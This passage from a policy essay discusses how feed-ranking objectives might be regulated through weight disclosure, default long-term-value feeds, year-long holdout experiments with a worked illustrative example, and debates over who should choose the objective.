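Platforms would publish only the quartile of each weight, such as whether a term is in the top quarter. The group chose quartiles because raw weights are hard to interpret and companies might claim them as trade secrets. But quartiles can hide large differences between weights. If a formula has eight terms and comments have the second-largest weight, they are in the top quartile whether that weight is 5 or 50.

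Platforms would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. If a platform did not know what minors valued in the long term, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Outside the United States, where the law allows more, the group would make long-term value the default for adults too. Platforms could measure long-term value through surveys, users' stated preferences or other methods they chose.

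The group also proposes compulsory holdout experiments, in which a platform exempts some users from design changes for at least 12 months and compares them with everyone else. The platform would start a new holdout group each year, publish the results and have an outside auditor check them. Meta and Twitter have published results from holdouts that lasted years, in which some users saw no adverts or no personalised feed.

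### Comparing two objectives over a year

Suppose a feed's operator raises the comment weight from 1 to 5 in January and changes nothing else. It keeps 10,000 randomly chosen users on the old weight for a year and compares them with 10,000 others on the new one. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users in month 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per user per day in month 1 | 30 | 33 |
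| Daily users in month 12 | 8,000 | 7,400 |
| Minutes per user per day in month 12 | 30 | 32 |
| Remaining users who say their time was well spent | 62% | 55% |

In the first month, the new weight produces 330,000 minutes of use a day, 10 per cent more than the 300,000 under the old weight. By the twelfth month it produces 236,800 against 240,000, because more people have left. A company that ended the trial after four weeks would keep the new weight and might never learn that it later reduced use.

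The gap in daily users is 6 percentage points. With groups this large, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.2 points. The survey understates the difference in satisfaction because it leaves out people who stopped using the feed daily. Satisfied daily users make up 49.6 per cent of the original 10,000 in one group and 40.7 per cent in the other.

Real holdouts are harder to interpret. Platforms may change their ranking dozens or hundreds of times a year, and the proposed trial measures the combined effect, so a popular new feature could hide the damage from a bad objective. To isolate the effect of the comment weight, the operator would need another group that received every other change. The trial would also miss most of the effect that ranking has by changing what authors post, since both groups see those posts.

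A company could also rig the comparison by neglecting the old version. If it stopped retraining the holdout group's prediction model, that group's feed would get worse and the new version would look better. An auditor would therefore have to examine both systems as well as the published figures.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' help. The test ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides, and one added news from credible sources. The researchers analysed data from 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the normal ranking.

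On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes in use are some evidence that a different objective would not ruin a platform's business, although the experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers.

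Although the ranking slightly reduced political hostility, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. A platform that optimised for long-term value to users, as *Better Feeds* recommends, might therefore reject that ranking.

### Who should choose the objective

Platforms and their trade associations argue that deciding what to show people is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court left open whether that argument covers algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". The more companies say that a feed merely gives people what they want, the less it looks like their own speech, but if they say that the ranking expresses their values, they take more responsibility for what it promotes.

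China's rules show why people worry about giving this power to governments. The 2022 provisions that forbid addictive models also require companies to steer recommendations towards "mainstream values", according to China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*. The chatbot rules put emotional dependency in the same article as violations of "socialist core values" and "historical nihilism", an official term for departures from the Communist Party's account of history.

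Legislators can partly separate rules that depend on content from rules that don't. A limit on rewarding viewing time applies whatever a video is about, while enforcing a duty to promote mainstream values requires judging what each video says. But the European Commission's case against TikTok's main feed depends partly on what the videos are about.

Others think governments are treating ordinary enjoyment as a disorder. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis and that the European Commission has conflated addiction with attention and engagement. It asks whether a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use would also cover books and television. That is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a feed can keep people longer than they want to stay without making them ill. A law could refer to that effect instead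 of addiction, and a platform could measure it by withholding a change to the feed from some users and surveying both groups.

Regulating the objective could also make a mistake compulsory. On Twitter, ranking by users' stated preferences favoured posts that agreed with their politics, even though the method sounds safe. A company can reverse a bad ranking weight in a day, but if the law requires that weight, correcting it might take a legislature years.

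The usual reply is that a small number of employees already choose the feed's weights, and most users keep the default. Moehring and colleagues think alternative feeds are rare mainly because what is profitable for a platform differs from what is good for its users and for society. Users can leave, but that puts little pressure on a company if they cannot see what its feed optimises and all their friends are still on the platform.

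This reply shows that companies need to justify their choice of objective, but not that officials would choose better. It therefore supports disclosure and long trials more strongly than it supports a legally prescribed objective. A ban is easier to justify for children, who are less able to judge when a service is exploiting them, and for services designed to make people dependent.

*Better Feeds* suggests that platforms could ask small groups of users to deliberate at length about what a feed should aim for. A platform could show such a group the results of a year-long trial, including how many people left and how many felt their time was well spent, and ask which version of the feed they would want. The group could speak for users, but people who have never used the app, such as some of those attacked in quarrelsome posts, would need another way to be heard.
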